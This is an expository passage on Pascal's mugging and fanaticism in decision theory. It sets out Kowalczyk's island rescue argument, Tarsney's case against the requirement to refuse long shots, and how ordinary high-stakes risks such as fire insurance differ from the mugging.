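In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk starts with a case that hardly anyone would call fanatical. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. A rescue boat is certain to reach the small island if it tries, but it can reach the large one only if the sea is calm, which has a probability of 1/3. The captain can try to reach only one island.

Now suppose the captain knows the five people's names but not who is on which island, and every arrangement is equally likely.

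| | Go to the small island | Go to the large island |
|---|---|---|
| People saved if the sea is calm (1/3) | 1 | 4 |
| People saved if the sea is stormy (2/3) | 1 | 0 |
| Each person's chance of rescue | 3/15 | 4/15 |

Going to the large island gives everyone a better chance, so it seems better. Learning the names of the people on each island does not change how many the captain would save in either kind of weather. If it does not matter who survives, going to the large island is still better when the captain knows where everyone is.

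The argument works for any numbers. Suppose the small island has one person, the large island has 10¹⁸, and the chance of a calm sea is 10⁻¹⁶. If nobody knows who is on which island, each person has about a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of rescue if the boat goes to the small island and a 10⁻¹⁶ chance, a hundred times higher, if it goes to the large one. Everyone wants the best chance of surviving, so nobody has to weigh a small chance of a large benefit against a larger chance of a small one. Kowalczyk points out that people who are averse to risk, or who ignore small probabilities in their own lives, can accept this reasoning. It would not persuade someone who ignores small probabilities when judging what is best overall.

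The difficulty arises when infinitely many people are in danger. Suppose they stand in an endless row, and a captain can choose between two plans. The first saves the first person with probability 1/3, the first two with probability 2/9, the first four with probability 4/27, and so on. The second saves the same numbers with the same probabilities, but in each case the people right after those the first plan would have saved. For example, it saves only the second person with probability 1/3, and only the third and fourth with probability 2/9.

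| People | Chance of rescue under the first plan | Chance under the second plan |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0 |
| Second person | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Next two | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Next four | 8/27 | 4/27 |

Everyone has a better chance under the first plan, so it should be better. But both plans have the same chance of saving any given number of people, so they should be equally good. Kowalczyk's principles therefore contradict each other, and at least one needs a restriction. He quotes Russell's worry that similar restrictions may show "there is something wrong about the underlying ideas".

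Kowalczyk replies that "better" may have no single correct meaning in infinite cases. He compares this to asking whether there are more whole numbers than square numbers. We can pair each whole number with its square, which suggests that there are equally many of each, but the squares are only some of the whole numbers, which suggests that there are fewer squares. Different definitions of "more numerous" keep different parts of our ordinary idea, but they all give the same answers for finite collections. Similarly, every reasonable definition of "better" might imply that the captain should go to the large island when finitely many people are in danger. This defence is plausible, but it depends on a theory of meaning that Kowalczyk only sketches.

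He also explains why we may be right to hesitate about particular long shots. Suppose an expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, with a margin of error of 1 in 100 quadrillion. The average number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so we cannot be confident that the donation is better than saving one life. But if errors in either direction are equally likely, the average is still 1.25 lives, so the uncertainty gives an expected value maximiser no reason to refuse.

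His conclusion is about which result is better, and he does not claim that people are always obliged to bring that result about. The conclusion applies more directly to a mugger who promises to save other people than to Bostrom's mugger, who offers one man extra days of life.

#### Tarsney's middle position

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, distinguishes between denying that people must accept long shots and claiming that they must refuse them, and argues against the second claim. Most real decisions are not between a sure thing and a tiny chance. For example, a voter's favourite candidate usually has a fair chance of winning already, and one more vote raises that chance very slightly. Anyone who thinks it irrational to give up a sure good for a tiny chance should presumably say the same about giving one up for a tiny increase in a chance.

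Suppose a fair coin will decide whether Pascal gets 10¹⁸ happy days or 10¹⁸ miserable ones. The mugger offers to raise the probability of the happy days by 10⁻¹⁶ in exchange for the wallet. Tail discounting and bounded utility, the two repairs that recommend refusing Bostrom's original offer, both recommend accepting this one. Tail discounting removes only a millionth of the probability from each end, so the whole increase still counts. Under bounded utility, even with K at one million, both outcomes are so close to the limits that one more happy day adds only about 10⁻³⁰ to Pascal's utility in either. Raising the probability of the happy days adds 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

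Tarsney proves that no theory can satisfy both the general requirement to refuse and three modest principles: preferences should not be circular, a weak form of dominance should hold, and it should always be possible to make an outcome better or worse. Someone who believes in a best possible outcome could reject the last principle, but most defenders of bounded utility think outcomes can always improve, if only by smaller and smaller amounts.

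This argument shows that people need not refuse to pay, but it doesn't show that they must pay. Tarsney can derive a weak form of fanaticism only by assuming completeness and transitivity, which are more controversial than the other principles. He would rather give up completeness and let people have no preference between some sure goods and some long shots. Pascal could then rationally either keep his wallet or hand it over.

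### Ordinary risks with high stakes

People often use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with high stakes. Sotala rejects this use in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* and uses the term for the more general problem that the probability makes no difference, because someone can always choose a payoff large enough to outweigh it.

Fire insurance differs from Pascal's mugging because the probability and the stakes come from separate evidence, and either could show that the insurance is a bad deal. Suppose a family has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing a house worth $300,000. The average loss is $300, so insurance for $350 may be sensible. If the family learned that the chance was one in a billion, the average loss would be a small fraction of a cent, and they should not buy the insurance. The seller could not make up for the lower probability by claiming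 that the house was worth a trillion dollars.

Yudkowsky similarly complains that people now apply the term to any charity with large ambitions, though high stakes do not imply a low probability. He regrets inventing it. He also thinks that Hanson's penalty causes no trouble for stakes the size of the visible universe. If people now alive can affect 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life, the penalty gives this a starting probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. 226 bits of evidence can overcome that, and looking around a room on Earth supplies far more.

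The same test helps with less familiar risks. Kowalczyk cites Bostrom's suggestion that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of one percent might be a hundred times as important as saving a million lives. This implies about 10¹⁶ future lives, an estimate based on how long people could live on Earth. If the reduction in risk were a trillion times smaller, it would save only a ten-thousandth of a life on average, and nobody could restore the argument just by naming a larger population. People may still doubt both the population estimate and the reduction in risk, or refuse to act on such small probabilities for the reasons that lead them to bounded utility. But they can look for evidence about each figure, which they cannot do when a mugger chooses the prize after hearing the odds.
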